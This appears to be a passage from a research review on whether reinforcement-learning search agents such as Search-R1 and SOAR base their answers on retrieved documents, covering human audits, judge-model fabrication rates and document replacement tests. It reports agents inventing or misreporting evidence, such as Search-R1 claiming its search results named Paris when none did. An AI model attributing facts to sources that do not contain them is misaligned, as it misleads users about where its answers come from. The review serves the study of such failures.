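Besides sample size, a difficulty is that the six pools contain different questions, because each includes only those its agent got right after searching. In this study, Search-R1 scored 0.352 exact match on NQ and prompted search scored 0.250. The additional questions that Search-R1 answers correctly may well be ones where good evidence is harder to find.

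This can mislead. Suppose an untrained agent searches and answers correctly on 100 of 400 questions, and the retrieved documents fully support 80 of those answers. After training, it answers the same 100 correctly, now with full support for 85, and also gets 50 harder questions right, with full support for 30. The supported share of its correct answers falls from 80% to 77%, even though support improved on the original 100 questions and the number of correct, fully supported answers rose from 80 to 115.

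### The same 600 questions for every agent

The second audit avoids this problem by giving every agent the same 600 NQ questions and counting all of them, including those the agent got wrong. Each question falls into one of five groups. The last column is a summary score that Cheng and colleagues call unconditional grounded accuracy.

| Agent | Correct without searching | Correct, fully supported | Correct, partially supported | Correct, unsupported | Wrong | Unconditional grounded accuracy |
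|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted search | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.215 |
| Search-R1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.275 |
| Search-E1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5 judge | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.355 |
| Search-G1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.360 |

Search-R1 searched and answered correctly on 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.28 of the questions. Of those answers, 0.06 / 0.28, or about 21%, were unsupported. Because the table gives only two decimals, the share could be anywhere from 19% to 24%, and sampling error widens the range to roughly 15–28%, which is compatible with the 17.2% from the first audit. For prompted search, the unsupported share is 0.05 / 0.19, or about 26%, with a sampling range of 18–34%. The untrained model again has the higher rate, and the ranges again overlap.

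The raw shares are more informative than these ratios because they are all out of the same 600 questions. Between prompted search and Search-R1, the share of questions with a correct searched answer rose by a net nine points. Fully supported answers rose from 9% of questions to 15%, partially supported ones from 5% to 7%, and unsupported ones from 5% to 6%. The six-point rise in fully supported answers has a rough interval of 2 to 10 points, even if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated samples. On NQ, training this agent clearly produced more correct answers that the documents support, while the number of unsupported ones stayed about the same or rose slightly.

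Using the same questions for both agents also makes comparisons more precise, because a question that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other, and pairing cancels much of that variation. In a third comparison from the same study, annotators judged Search-G1 and the GPT-5 judge agent on 270 matched questions, 90 each from NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Search-G1's unsupported rate was 3.7 points lower, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the separate pools of 180, the gap was almost the same, 3.3 points, but its interval runs from 8.5 points lower to 1.8 points higher. The larger size of the matched sample explains only part of this gain in precision. Cheng and colleagues don't report a matched test for Search-R1 and prompted search, the comparison that would best isolate the effect of training.

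### What unconditional grounded accuracy counts

The summary score adds up three of the five groups, with half credit for partial support:

unconditional grounded accuracy = correct without searching + correct and fully supported + 0.5 × correct and partially supported

For Search-R1 that is 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.035 = 0.275. "Unconditional" means the denominator includes every question, so an agent can't raise its score by answering only a few easy questions with excellent evidence.

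The published 95% intervals are 0.240 to 0.312 for Search-R1 and 0.184 to 0.248 for prompted search. They overlap slightly, but the difference of 0.060 has an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11, so the improvement is probably more than sampling error. Cheng and colleagues obtained the published intervals by resampling questions, so the intervals don't include the variation from retraining the same agent with a different random seed.

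The word "grounded" in the name needs some care, because an answer given without searching gets full credit even though no document supports it. This follows from the aim of Search-G1, which is to search only when the model can't answer by itself. The result is odd in trajectory B of the Corvell example, where the agent earned nothing because it ran a useless search and then answered from memory. It would have earned full credit for giving the same answer from memory without searching.

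Without the direct answers, Search-R1 scores 0.185 and prompted search scores 0.115, so the improvement remains. The GPT-5 judge agent leads with 0.245, followed by Search-G1 with 0.240, whereas Search-G1 leads on the published score. The gap between them is very small on both scores.

The five groups also show what share of all Search-R1's correct answers the retrieved documents fully support, which neither the score nor the first audit measures. Search-R1 answered 37% of the questions correctly and had full support for 15% of the questions, or about 41% of its correct answers. Another 24% of its correct answers involved no search.

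### A larger comparison by string matching

Human labels are expensive, so these samples are small. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a much cruder check to compare trained and untrained agents on 51,713 questions. They counted how often the text of an accepted answer appeared anywhere in what the agent had retrieved. They call correct answers that pass this check "supported", but a match doesn't establish support, as in the Berlin nightlife example.

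They trained their own copy of Search-R1 from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers whose text appeared in the retrieved passages.

| Question set | Type | Before training | After Search-R1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Single-hop | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| TriviaQA | Single-hop | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PopQA | Single-hop | 88.0% | 97.5% |
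| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 88.3% | 71.8% |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop | 84.0% | 42.9% |

The share rose on five sets and fell on two. Liu and colleagues report an overall rise from 75.0% to 76.9%, which they get by multiplying two separately averaged rates and dividing by average accuracy. A plain average of the seven shares instead falls from 79.9% to 77.1%. No single figure can show whether training helped here, and the pattern across question types is more useful.

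On MuSiQue, the share of questions with a correct answer that also appeared in the retrieved passages rose only from 9.1% to 9.9% after training. Overall accuracy by the same lenient standard, calculated from the published shares, rose from about 10.3% to 13.8%, so most of the improvement came from answers whose text the agent had never retrieved. The trained agent also found the answer text less often, on 21.9% of questions compared with 25.8% before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that it increasingly answered from memory, which is plausible, though lucky guesses would produce the same pattern. The share of correct answers that appeared in the passages fell more steeply on Bamboogle, where the published figures correspond to 21 of 25 correct answers before training and 15 of 35 after. That drop is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, but it comes from a single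 set of only 125 questions.

This contrasts with the human audit on NQ, where most of the additional correct answers had full support. The effect of outcome training on support seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to retrieve. If the right passage usually turns up on the first search, reading it is the easiest way to earn the reward. If a question takes three or four lookups and the agent seldom reaches the last document, it earns more of its reward without reading that document. This makes it more regrettable that the question set in the first human audit is not named.

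String matching makes errors in both directions. Liu and colleagues ran their matcher on the documents that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as evidence, and it missed the answer in 3.61% of cases. Nearly all of these were yes-or-no questions, where the answer has to be inferred and the word "yes" needn't appear. Without them the figure was 0.04%, so the matcher rarely misses real evidence for an ordinary answer. They didn't measure how often it accepts a passage that mentions the answer without supporting it. By string matching, the trained agent's figure on NQ was 97.4%, whereas a human audit of Search-R1's correct searched answers found that only 54% had full support and 79% had at least partial support. The two studies trained different agents, so we can't attribute the whole gap to string matching, but it is a reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

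### The version of Search-R1 under review

The annotators reviewed a version of Search-R1 that Cheng and colleagues retrained in their own setup, not the one that Jin and colleagues released. Cheng and colleagues added a fixed bonus of 0.5 for a correct answer given without searching, to match the largest bonus that Search-G1 can earn for a direct answer. They describe the retrained agent as a reference point for outcome-plus-directness training.

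The bonus could lower the unsupported rate, because when an agent skips a needless search and answers from memory, that answer is no longer counted among those given after a search. The bonus could also make the agent less practiced at searching. The data don't separate these effects, and the bonus didn't visibly increase direct answers. Search-R1 answered 9% of the 600 questions correctly without searching, compared with 10% for prompted search.

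The copy trained by Liu and colleagues started from the same model but scored 47.2% exact match on NQ, compared with 35.2% for the version in the human audits. At most 2.6% of its correct NQ answers came without a search, since such answers can't pass the string match. The figure for the audited version was 24%. The bonus can't be the only reason for this difference, because the untrained agents in the two studies differ in the same way, with at most 11% in one and 34% in the other. Prompts and tool formats probably matter too. The human audits covered one trained version of Search-R1, and another version could have a noticeably different rate.

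Model size may also affect how often correct answers are unsupported. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found the answer text in the retrieved passages for 89.3% of correct answers before training and 92.3% after. These shares are higher than at 3 billion parameters, but annotators did not check a model of that larger size in either study. A larger model retrieves better but can also answer more questions without retrieval, so the rate of unsupported answers could rise or fall with size.

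Every question in the human audits has a short reference answer, and the annotators saw only answers that matched it exactly. The audits therefore don't cover longer answers, which contain several claims that can each have or lack support. The agents also searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which limits what they can find. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found gaps in that copy, and fixing them improved results more than switching between training algorithms did. When the relevant page is missing, a correct answer will be unsupported however carefully the agent searches. This may explain some of Search-R1's 31 unsupported answers, but the labels don't distinguish these from answers where the agent missed or ignored a passage it could have found.

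## Invented and misreported evidence in the reasoning

The human audits scored Search-R1's answers but not its reasoning. Huang and colleagues examined the reasoning for evidence fabrication, which they define as departing from the information available to the agent, particularly when that information is insufficient to answer the question.

SOAR's developers tested it and several other agents on 51,713 questions from seven sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judged the attempts. It was prompted to decide whether the reasoning steps or the final answer depend on facts in the trajectory's information block, which holds the search results. It had to disregard whether the answer was correct, give a reason and return a single verdict, grounded or not. The rates are averages over four runs.

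Of four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, Search-R1 fabricated evidence most often, in 16.0% of attempts. The rate was 13.4% for IKEA (which balances using its own knowledge against searching), 11.1% for AutoRefine (which refines what it has retrieved as it reasons), and about 4% for SOAR.

The study's abstract describes fabrication as ending in an incorrect answer, but the published rate includes correct answers too:

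| Agent | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| SOAR without its source reward | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
| SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

These figures imply that about 23% of Search-R1's flagged attempts ended in a correct answer, and that 48.6% of its judged answers were correct. Its exact-match scores average 43% when weighted by the size of each question set. Huang and colleagues may have used a looser test of correctness when they grouped the answers, or left some attempts out.

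The 7.57% is well below the 17.2% of Search-R1's correct answers that human annotators found unsupported. The two studies trained different copies of the agent and used different standards for support. The annotators looked for text that establishes the answer, while the judge's prompt only requires the reasoning to depend on retrieved facts and doesn't specify how many. In trajectory C of the Corvell Observatory example, the architect's name comes from a passage but her birthplace doesn't, so a lenient judge could pass the trajectory.

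### A correct answer with an invented source

Huang and colleagues print an attempt in which Search-R1 was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803.

1. The agent wrote that it needed to find the location, and searched for the question almost word for word.
2. It got three passages. One covered the background, including the price of about $15 million. Another gave the date of signing, April 30, and the date the documents reached Washington. The last described the Senate's ratification and the transfer ceremonies in New Orleans and St. Louis. According to the researchers' notes, none of them mentioned Paris.
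3. The agent wrote that it knew from the search results that the signing took place in Paris, France.
4. It answered "Paris", which is correct.

Memory is a likelier explanation for the correct answer than chance, which is how Huang and colleagues explain it, because the place of signing is well known. The agent invented the source. It could have said that it remembered Paris, as in trajectory B, and earned the same reward, though the judge would probably have flagged that version too.

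### Inventing, misreporting, contradicting and ignoring

A verdict of "not grounded" can cover different kinds of error. Suppose the retrieved passage reads "Ines Marrow was born in Ghent and trained in Antwerp."

| Error | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Inventing a fact | "According to the passage, Marrow was born in 1871." |
| Misreporting the passage | "According to the passage, Marrow was born in Antwerp." |
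| Contradicting the passage | "The passage gives Ghent, but Marrow was born in Bruges." |
| Ignoring the passage | "Next I need to find out where Marrow was born." |

An agent invents evidence when it attributes to a passage a fact the passage doesn't contain, and misreports evidence when it distorts what the passage states. Both mislead a reader who trusts the agent's account of its sources. An agent that openly contradicts a passage doesn't mislead readers about the source, and it may be right if the passage is out of date. An agent can also ignore a passage, or fail Information-Think, without stating anything false.

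The judge would probably reject the invented date and the contradiction. Misreporting is harder to classify because "Antwerp" came from the passage. An agent that ignores the passage fails if it answers from memory, but may pass if it searches again and uses the next result. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents frequently fail to use retrieved text that supports the answer. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) uses a separate prompt to detect attempts in which the correct answer appeared in the search results but the agent passed over it.

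### How SOAR separates memory from retrieval

SOAR's designers blame fabrication on reasoning that mixes remembered and retrieved facts without marking which is which. Their remedy is to write the memory down:

1. The agent writes a search query, and the retriever returns three Wikipedia passages.
2. Meanwhile, the software gives the same model the query alone, without the reasoning so far, and asks it to list a fixed number of relevant facts from memory. Hiding the reasoning is meant to keep it from shaping what the model recalls.
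3. The software puts both sets of facts into the information block, with the recalled ones labeled "internal" and the retrieved ones "external".
4. The agent reasons about them and can search again. Before it answers, it must declare its source by writing either "internal" or "external".

The reward has three parts:

reward = answer correct + 0.2 × format correct + 0.1 × answer matches declared source

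Each part is 1 or 0, and the software normalizes the sum. The last part uses string matching to check whether the answer is consistent with the source the agent declared.

The second printed case shows the intended effect. The question is which film came out earlier, *Ek Ladka Ek Ladki* or *The Original Latin Kings of Comedy*. Search-R1 retrieved a 1992 release date for the first and nothing about the second. It wrote that it had found a date of 1978 for the second film, and answered wrongly. SOAR's first search was no better, and it recalled the same false date from memory, but labelled it "internal". It then decided to check the date, searched again, found 2002 and answered correctly.

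Separating the sources didn't reduce accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter SOAR averaged 0.414 exact match over the seven sets, compared with 0.386 for AutoRefine, the best of the other systems, and 0.372 for Search-R1. At 7 billion parameters, SOAR scored 0.448 and AutoRefine 0.425.

The declaration does not reliably show where an answer came from. If "Ghent" appears among both the recalled and the retrieved facts, the agent earns the bonus whichever source it declares. The agent also declares one source for the whole attempt, even if the architect's name came from a passage and her birthplace from memory. The reward checks only the final answer against the declared source, so a false statement earlier in the reasoning is not penalized by itself.

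The recalled facts can also be wrong, as the 1978 date shows. The elicitation prompt may contribute to these errors. Under its instructions, the model must not guess and must give only facts it is confident about, but it must also give an exact number of facts. A model that can confidently recall only one relevant fact can't follow both instructions.

### Whether SOAR's lower rate reflects less invention

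The judge looks for facts in the information block, which in SOAR's trajectories includes facts the model recalled from memory. Huang and colleagues describe no step that removes these recalled facts before judging. If SOAR had relied on the false 1978 date and answered wrongly, the judge could have called its reasoning grounded because the date was in the block. Search-R1 relied on the same date, but its block didn't contain it, so its attempt counts as fabrication. SOAR's rate is therefore lower partly because its recalled facts can count as evidence.

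The middle row of the first table shows how large this effect could be. That agent uses SOAR's format, with memory in the information block, but is not rewarded for matching the declared source. Its rate was 6.75%, so about 78% of the fall from 16.08% to 4.05% came with the format change, which also redefined what the judge accepts as evidence. Some of that fall may be real, because an agent that can label a fact as coming from its own memory has less need to attribute it to a passage.

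The remaining drop, from 6.75% to 4.05%, is between two agents with the same layout, so the layout can't explain it. But the added reward favors answers that match either the recalled facts or the retrieved evidence, so the agent may simply have followed its recalled facts more closely. Judging SOAR's attempts again with those facts removed from the block would show how much its use of retrieved evidence improved.

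The same problem affects a test with corrupted training data. Huang and colleagues picked obscure questions that the model could answer from memory, 5% of the training examples, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. On those questions, agents could earn the reward by answering from memory but not by reading carefully. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by 2.15 percentage points, IKEA's by 1.79 and AutoRefine's by 1.51. This is modest evidence that rewarding memory makes agents rely less on documents, though retraining alone might shift a rate by a point or two. SOAR's rate rose by only 0.33 points, but a shift toward memory would mostly not show up in its rate, because the judge can count memory as evidence.

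The researchers manually checked 200 randomly chosen verdicts from the judge and found 197 correct. But they applied the same criteria as the judge's prompt, so the check can't reveal faults in those criteria, including any in how they treat recalled facts.

High agreement is also easy to reach when most items have the same label, as they did for Think-Search. A judge that called everything grounded would be right on about 96% of SOAR's attempts. Three errors in 200 is an error rate of 1.5%, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. This rate is much lower than Search-R1's 16.08% but close to SOAR's 1.34% for correct answers, so the low figures are much less certain than the high ones.

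### How often other agents invent evidence

Benchmarks that examine whole trajectories report a wide range of rates, mostly for other kinds of agents. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, the closest match because it tests search agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1. Three experts labeled 190 trajectories, marking among other things whether the retrieved evidence supports the factual content of each reasoning step. Judge models then labeled 28,493 trajectories. Shao and colleagues conclude that the trained agents gather evidence well but struggle to reason from it. According to *DoGBench* (2026), which cites their results, these agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. An agent that answers too early has to fill in the missing information from memory or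 by guessing, but it doesn't necessarily attribute that information to the retrieved documents.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, studied systems that write long reports, including those from OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and Perplexity. They split the reasoning and reports into individual claims and checked each against everything the system had retrieved. Between 9.8% and 15.1% of claims had no support in the recorded trajectory. The researchers scored false citations separately.

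Those rates come from 100 tasks chosen to be difficult. Seventy-five were those on which two other agents had scored worst, and the researchers had altered the other 25 so that no answer existed. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary requests. Five of the six systems are commercial products, and Zhan and colleagues don't report which of them were trained with reinforcement learning.

Zhan and colleagues also scored neglected evidence, with a larger penalty when a system skipped highly relevant material and used less relevant material instead. Scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Salesforce's system had the lowest score, perhaps because it retrieved less and so had less to ignore. Systems that neglect more evidence evidently don't always invent more, since Perplexity scored 0.39 for neglect but its rate of unsupported claims, 9.8%, was close to the 10.6%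 for Salesforce's system.

Two benchmarks share the name TRACE. The one in *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests nine general-purpose models on tasks that combine tools and images. Its evaluator keeps an "evidence bank", a log of every tool call with its input and output, and checks whether each new thought follows from the log so far. Anything the model states from memory counts as hallucination, even if true, which is the opposite of how SOAR's information block treats memory.

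Averaged over four judge models, the rate ranged from 0.7% of steps for OpenAI's o3-mini to 18% for Llama-3.1-8B. This range excludes Mistral-7B, which scored near zero mainly because it gave up. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the judge, with Claude Sonnet 4 flagging 32% of its steps and Llama-3.3-70B flagging 5%. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini's general reasoning, but none of the nine models was built specifically as a search agent.

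The other TRACE, from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, does include agents whose training used reinforcement learning, such as ReSum-GRPO and WebSailor-V2. Its grounding score covers claims in the final answer, not the reasoning. An entailment model estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim, and the score is the geometric mean:

grounding = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

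If nine of ten claims are certain and the tenth has a probability of 0.01, the score is 0.63, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.90. ReSum-GRPO scored 0.88 and WebSailor-V2 0.92, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with no special agent training scored 0.80. The gap is consistent with training improving grounding, but the agents differ in too many other ways to attribute it to reinforcement learning.

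### How well judges locate the errors

All of these rates rely on automated scoring, and finding the faulty step in a long trajectory is much harder than scoring a short one. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, built mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rather than on models trained specifically to search. It counts a trajectory as hallucinated only if the final answer is wrong, so the Louisiana Purchase attempt would not count. It defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer.

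Of the 693 trajectories, 443 are hallucinated, but that share is a poor estimate of how often agents hallucinate, because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four judge models fully agreed. The published percentages imply that 82 of the 443 errors, or about 19%, fall under retrieval, which includes bad queries and incorrect sources as well as misreported passages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro located the responsible step most often, in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random choice. On retrieval errors, it was correct in 45.1% of cases and GPT-5 in 26.8%. GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received the trajectory one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. Its accuracy was lower on longer trajectories, at 40.3% for those of up to five steps and 23.9% for those of eleven or more. The human annotators also found the task difficult,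 initially agreeing on the step in 77.9% of cases.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in otherwise intact trajectories and reports, so the location of each error is known. The trajectories came from DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two research agents whose training included reinforcement learning. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered copy. For unfaithful reasoning, the best of 14 judges succeeded on 38.0% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 on 33.8%. Ties counted as failures, so these figures can't be compared with a 50% chance baseline. Still, the judges usually missed the planted error or failed to lower the score for it. The 14 judges did not include GPT-5.6-Sol, the newer model that judged SOAR. Search-R1's trajectories are also much shorter than those of DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch.

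Kim and colleagues report far better results for planted errors. Judges given the evidence bank labeled between 93.8% and 96.0% of steps correctly, but that accuracy includes the clean steps. If 10 of 100 steps contain an invented fact, a judge that passes all the clean steps but catches only four of the bad ones is right on 94 steps. The measured invention rate would be 4%, when the true rate is 10%.

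## Changing or deleting the retrieved documents

Even a judge that detects every invented fact can't establish where a well-supported answer came from. The agent may have been able to give the answer before it read the passage, as in trajectory A of the Corvell Observatory example.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text and cite it. They took short statements, usually two to four tokens long, for which the model had cited a document, appended them to other documents without any factual context, and had the model answer again. Among the answers that repeated the statement, 12% cited the altered document when it was a random one, and 57% did when it was relevant but had not been cited before. A bare name at the end of a document isn't evidence for an answer, so the model often seems to settle on an answer and then cite a document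 that contains the words. Search-R1 gives no citations, so agents like it have to be tested by changing the documents and checking whether the answer changes.

### Replacing the answer in the documents

Cheng and colleagues ran such a test on attempts in which the agent searched and then answered correctly:

1. The evaluation program finds the retrieved documents that contain the answer and replaces it with another entity or value, such as "Bruges" for "Ghent".
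2. The model generates a new answer from the altered documents.
3. The program classes the new answer as following the change ("Bruges"), invariant ("Ghent") or other ("Antwerp", say).

Their main measure is the invariant share:

D-Inv = invariant / (following + invariant + other)

A lower D-Inv means fewer answers stayed the same after the change. The table gives D-Inv for agents built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, along with two composite scores, TC and S-TC, for which higher is better.

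| Agent | D-Inv, NQ | TC, NQ | D-Inv, 2WikiMultiHopQA | TC, 2WikiMultiHopQA | S-TC, 1,024 2WikiMultiHopQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted search | 6.9% | 0.930 | 8.5% | 0.877 | 0.608 |
| Search-R1 | 4.9% | 0.917 | 5.8% | 0.913 | 0.534 |
| Search-G1 | 3.4% | 0.976 | 3.1% | 0.972 | 0.655 |

At 7 billion parameters, the three agents' D-Inv scores on NQ are 6.1%, 4.6% and 2.8%. By this measure, all three, including the one with no search training, nearly always give up a correct answer when the documents contradict it.

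The differences between agents are small. If about a third of prompted search's correct answers came without a search, as in the human audit of 600 NQ questions, its 6.9% amounts to about 40 answers. Sampling error on that figure alone is about two points either way, so it isn't clear that Search-R1's 4.9% is lower. There is better evidence that Search-G1 improves on Search-R1, since its D-Inv is 1.5 points lower, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.5 points that allows for variation between training runs and between questions.

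An answer can depend on a document that doesn't support it. Human annotators found that about 21% of the correct answers Search-R1 gave on NQ after searching were unsupported, far more than the 4.9% that stayed the same when the answer in the documents was replaced. A passage may mention the right name without establishing that it answers the question, and an agent that copied the name will copy its replacement too. The replacement test also presumably excludes attempts whose documents never mention the answer, since there is nothing to replace.

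### Answers that are neither the old one nor the new one

The test adapts an older method. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) substituted entities in the passages given to question-answering models and reported a memorization ratio. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives the formula:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

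The memorization ratio leaves out answers that neither follow the change nor stay invariant, whereas D-Inv counts them in the denominator. Suppose 100 answers split into 75 that follow the change, 5 that are invariant and 20 others. D-Inv is 5% and the memorization ratio is 6.25%. If the edit confuses the model more, so that only 35 answers follow the change and 60 are others, D-Inv stays at 5% but the memorization ratio doubles to 12.5%.

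An "other" answer is weak evidence that the model used the altered fact, because an edit can apparently change a model's answer without giving it any new information. The 2021 study also replaced answers with different names for the same thing. Its model, a version of Google's T5 trained on NQ, still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the replacement at least 15% of the time.

TC partly shows how often this happened to the search agents. It averages a score over all correct answers, including those given without a search:

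TC = (direct + following + 0.6 × other + 0.3 × invariant) / all correct answers tested

The weights are arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues describe them as heuristic and treat D-Inv as the primary measure. An agent with 80 following and 20 invariant answers scores 0.86, the same as one with 65 following and 35 other answers, although D-Inv is 20% for the first and zero for the second. Direct answers also raise the score. Adding 100 correct answers from memory would lift either agent from 0.86 to 0.93.

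Still, TC and D-Inv together allow a rough estimate of the "other" share. On the audited NQ questions, about 24% of Search-R1's correct answers were direct. If the same holds for the whole test set, about 19% of its correct searched answers changed to something other than the original or replacement answer when the documents changed. The same calculation gives about 15% for prompted search and 2% for Search-G1. This explains how Search-R1 can have a better D-Inv than prompted search but a worse TC. Search-R1 probably followed the replacement in about 76% of cases, not the 95% a reader might infer from D-Inv alone.

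### Deleting the documents instead

For Search-G1's training, Cheng and colleagues used the deletion test described earlier, which takes away the passages but not the reasoning. The share of answers that stayed the same is much higher than in the replacement test:

| Model and questions | Attempts tested | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged when the reasoning is deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, NQ | 3,663 correct attempts | 45.0% | Not reported |
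| 3B, NQ | Separate label audit | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| 3B, HotpotQA | Separate label audit | 28.8% | 25.9% |
| 7B, NQ | Separate label audit | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| 7B, HotpotQA | Separate label audit | 33.2% | 30.4% |

The top row comes from a pool of attempts used to test whether the model's internal states predict the result of deletion. The model kept its answer in 1,648 of the pool's 3,663 correct attempts. The other rows come from an audit of the deletion labels, for which Cheng and colleagues instead report the share of attempts in which the answer changed. They call this share a "reliance rate", and it is 0.724 for the 3-billion-parameter model on NQ. They name the model size and question set in each case but not the stage of training, so none of these figures is a rate for Search-R1.

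The two NQ figures at 3 billion parameters, 45.0% and 27.6%, may differ because they cover different attempts. The 45.0% figure covers only correct answers. The 27.6% figure may also include wrong ones, because the deletion labels apply to any valid attempt with a search. Wrong answers are often guesses, and a model that guesses again will often guess differently. If 40% of the audited attempts were correct and 45% of those kept their answer, about 16% of the wrong ones would have to keep theirs to give 27.6% overall. That seems plausible, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

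A stricter version of the test also removes the reasoning, in case it already contains the answer, which barely changes the result. On NQ at 3 billion parameters, the two versions agree on 95.3% of attempts, and the share of answers that stay the same is 2.3 points lower in the stricter test. Together, these figures imply that about 3.5% of answers change only in the stricter test and about 1.2% only in the ordinary one.

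That is fewer than one might expect, since published Search-R1 models usually write the answer in their last block of reasoning. The agents here may write less. On NQ, the 3-billion-parameter Search-G1 generates an average of 85 tokens per question, including its queries, compared with 149 for Search-R1.

Some changed answers don't reflect reliance on the documents. The original answer is a random sample and the new one is the model's most likely continuation, so they can differ by chance. When Cheng and colleagues matched the sampling in two ways, 93% and 96% of the labels stayed the same. The program also compares answers as strings, so it counts "Ghent, Belgium" as a change from "Ghent". Finally, a transcript with its passages cut out is unlike the model's usual input, which may itself change the answer.

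### Why deletion and replacement disagree

The main reason is probably that a model can still give a memorized answer when the passage is deleted, but may follow a passage that contradicts that answer.

| The agent | After deletion | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't know the answer and reads it in a passage | Changes | Follows |
| knows the answer but defers to the passage | Unchanged | Follows |
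| knows the answer and disregards the passage | Unchanged | Invariant |

Deleting the documents therefore shows whether the agent needed them, and replacing them shows whether they can override its memorized answer. An agent in the middle row can answer this question without documents but still repeats whatever the documents contain.

The model may already know the answers to many of the questions that Search-R1 gets right. Without retrieval, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model answers 512 of the 3,610 NQ questions exactly right. That is 14% of the test set, but it could be as much as 40% of the about 1,270 questions that Search-R1 answers correctly. Memory could therefore account for most of a 45% share of unchanged answers, even if the agent reads its passages carefully.

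Neither test shows where the original answer came from in these cases. According to Wallat and colleagues, if a model relied on a document, changing the relevant information should either change its answer or lead it to the same answer another way, such as from memory or another document. An agent may have taken "Ghent" from the passage in the original run, then answered "Ghent" again after the change because "Bruges" conflicted with its memory. The test would class that answer as invariant, although the agent had used the passage in the original run.

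If an evaluator changes only some of the documents, the others can still lead the model to the original answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models leaned toward the original answer when only part of the evidence was altered. When all of it was altered, between 2% and 15% of answers still came from memory. D-Inv falls within that range, though the two measures treat "other" answers differently.

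The replacement results are also inconsistent. S-TC uses the same weights as TC but counts only answers given after a search. On a fixed set of 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-R1 has an S-TC of 0.534, below prompted search at 0.608, although it has the better D-Inv and TC on the full set. Excluding direct answers should lower both agents' scores, and could reverse their order if one answers directly more often.

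But that can't be the whole explanation. Every answer that isn't invariant scores at least 0.6, so an average of 0.534 requires at least 22% of answers to be invariant, even if none of them followed the change:

0.78 × 0.6 + 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.534

Search-R1's D-Inv is 5.8% on the full set and 22% on the subset. The subset contains about 290 of Search-R1's correct answers, too many for chance to explain the difference. Search-R1 also averaged 1.94 searches per question on the subset, compared with 3.40 on the full set, so the two evaluations must have differed in more than the choice of questions. Search-G1 does better than Search-R1 in both. The evidence conflicts on whether training on outcomes alone made the model depend more on its documents.

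### Documents that matter earlier in the search

Both tests change or delete documents only after the search has ended, so they don't detect the influence of documents that redirected the search, such as the passage in trajectory C that gave the agent the architect's name.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, removed one document at a time and replayed the rest of the attempt. They used Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to search but not trained to, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but didn't give her party. A reader with only that passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent needed her name for its next query.

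The same question shows that a document can support the answer without affecting it. Another early passage describes Lingle as the first Republican governor since 1962. If the agent later retrieves a second passage about her party, that passage is good evidence, but removing it doesn't change the answer. A test that removes one document at a time would count both passages as unnecessary, even if the agent needed at least one of them to answer. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting all the documents at once.

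For each removal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues combined the effects on the answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns into one score. By that score, 35.7% of 23,322 document observations helped the agent even though the document was no use to a reader who saw it alone. On average, however, removing a document slightly improved the final answer, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of these apparent benefits may only reflect how easily any change alters the course of a search. The 35.7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of documents that were essential.

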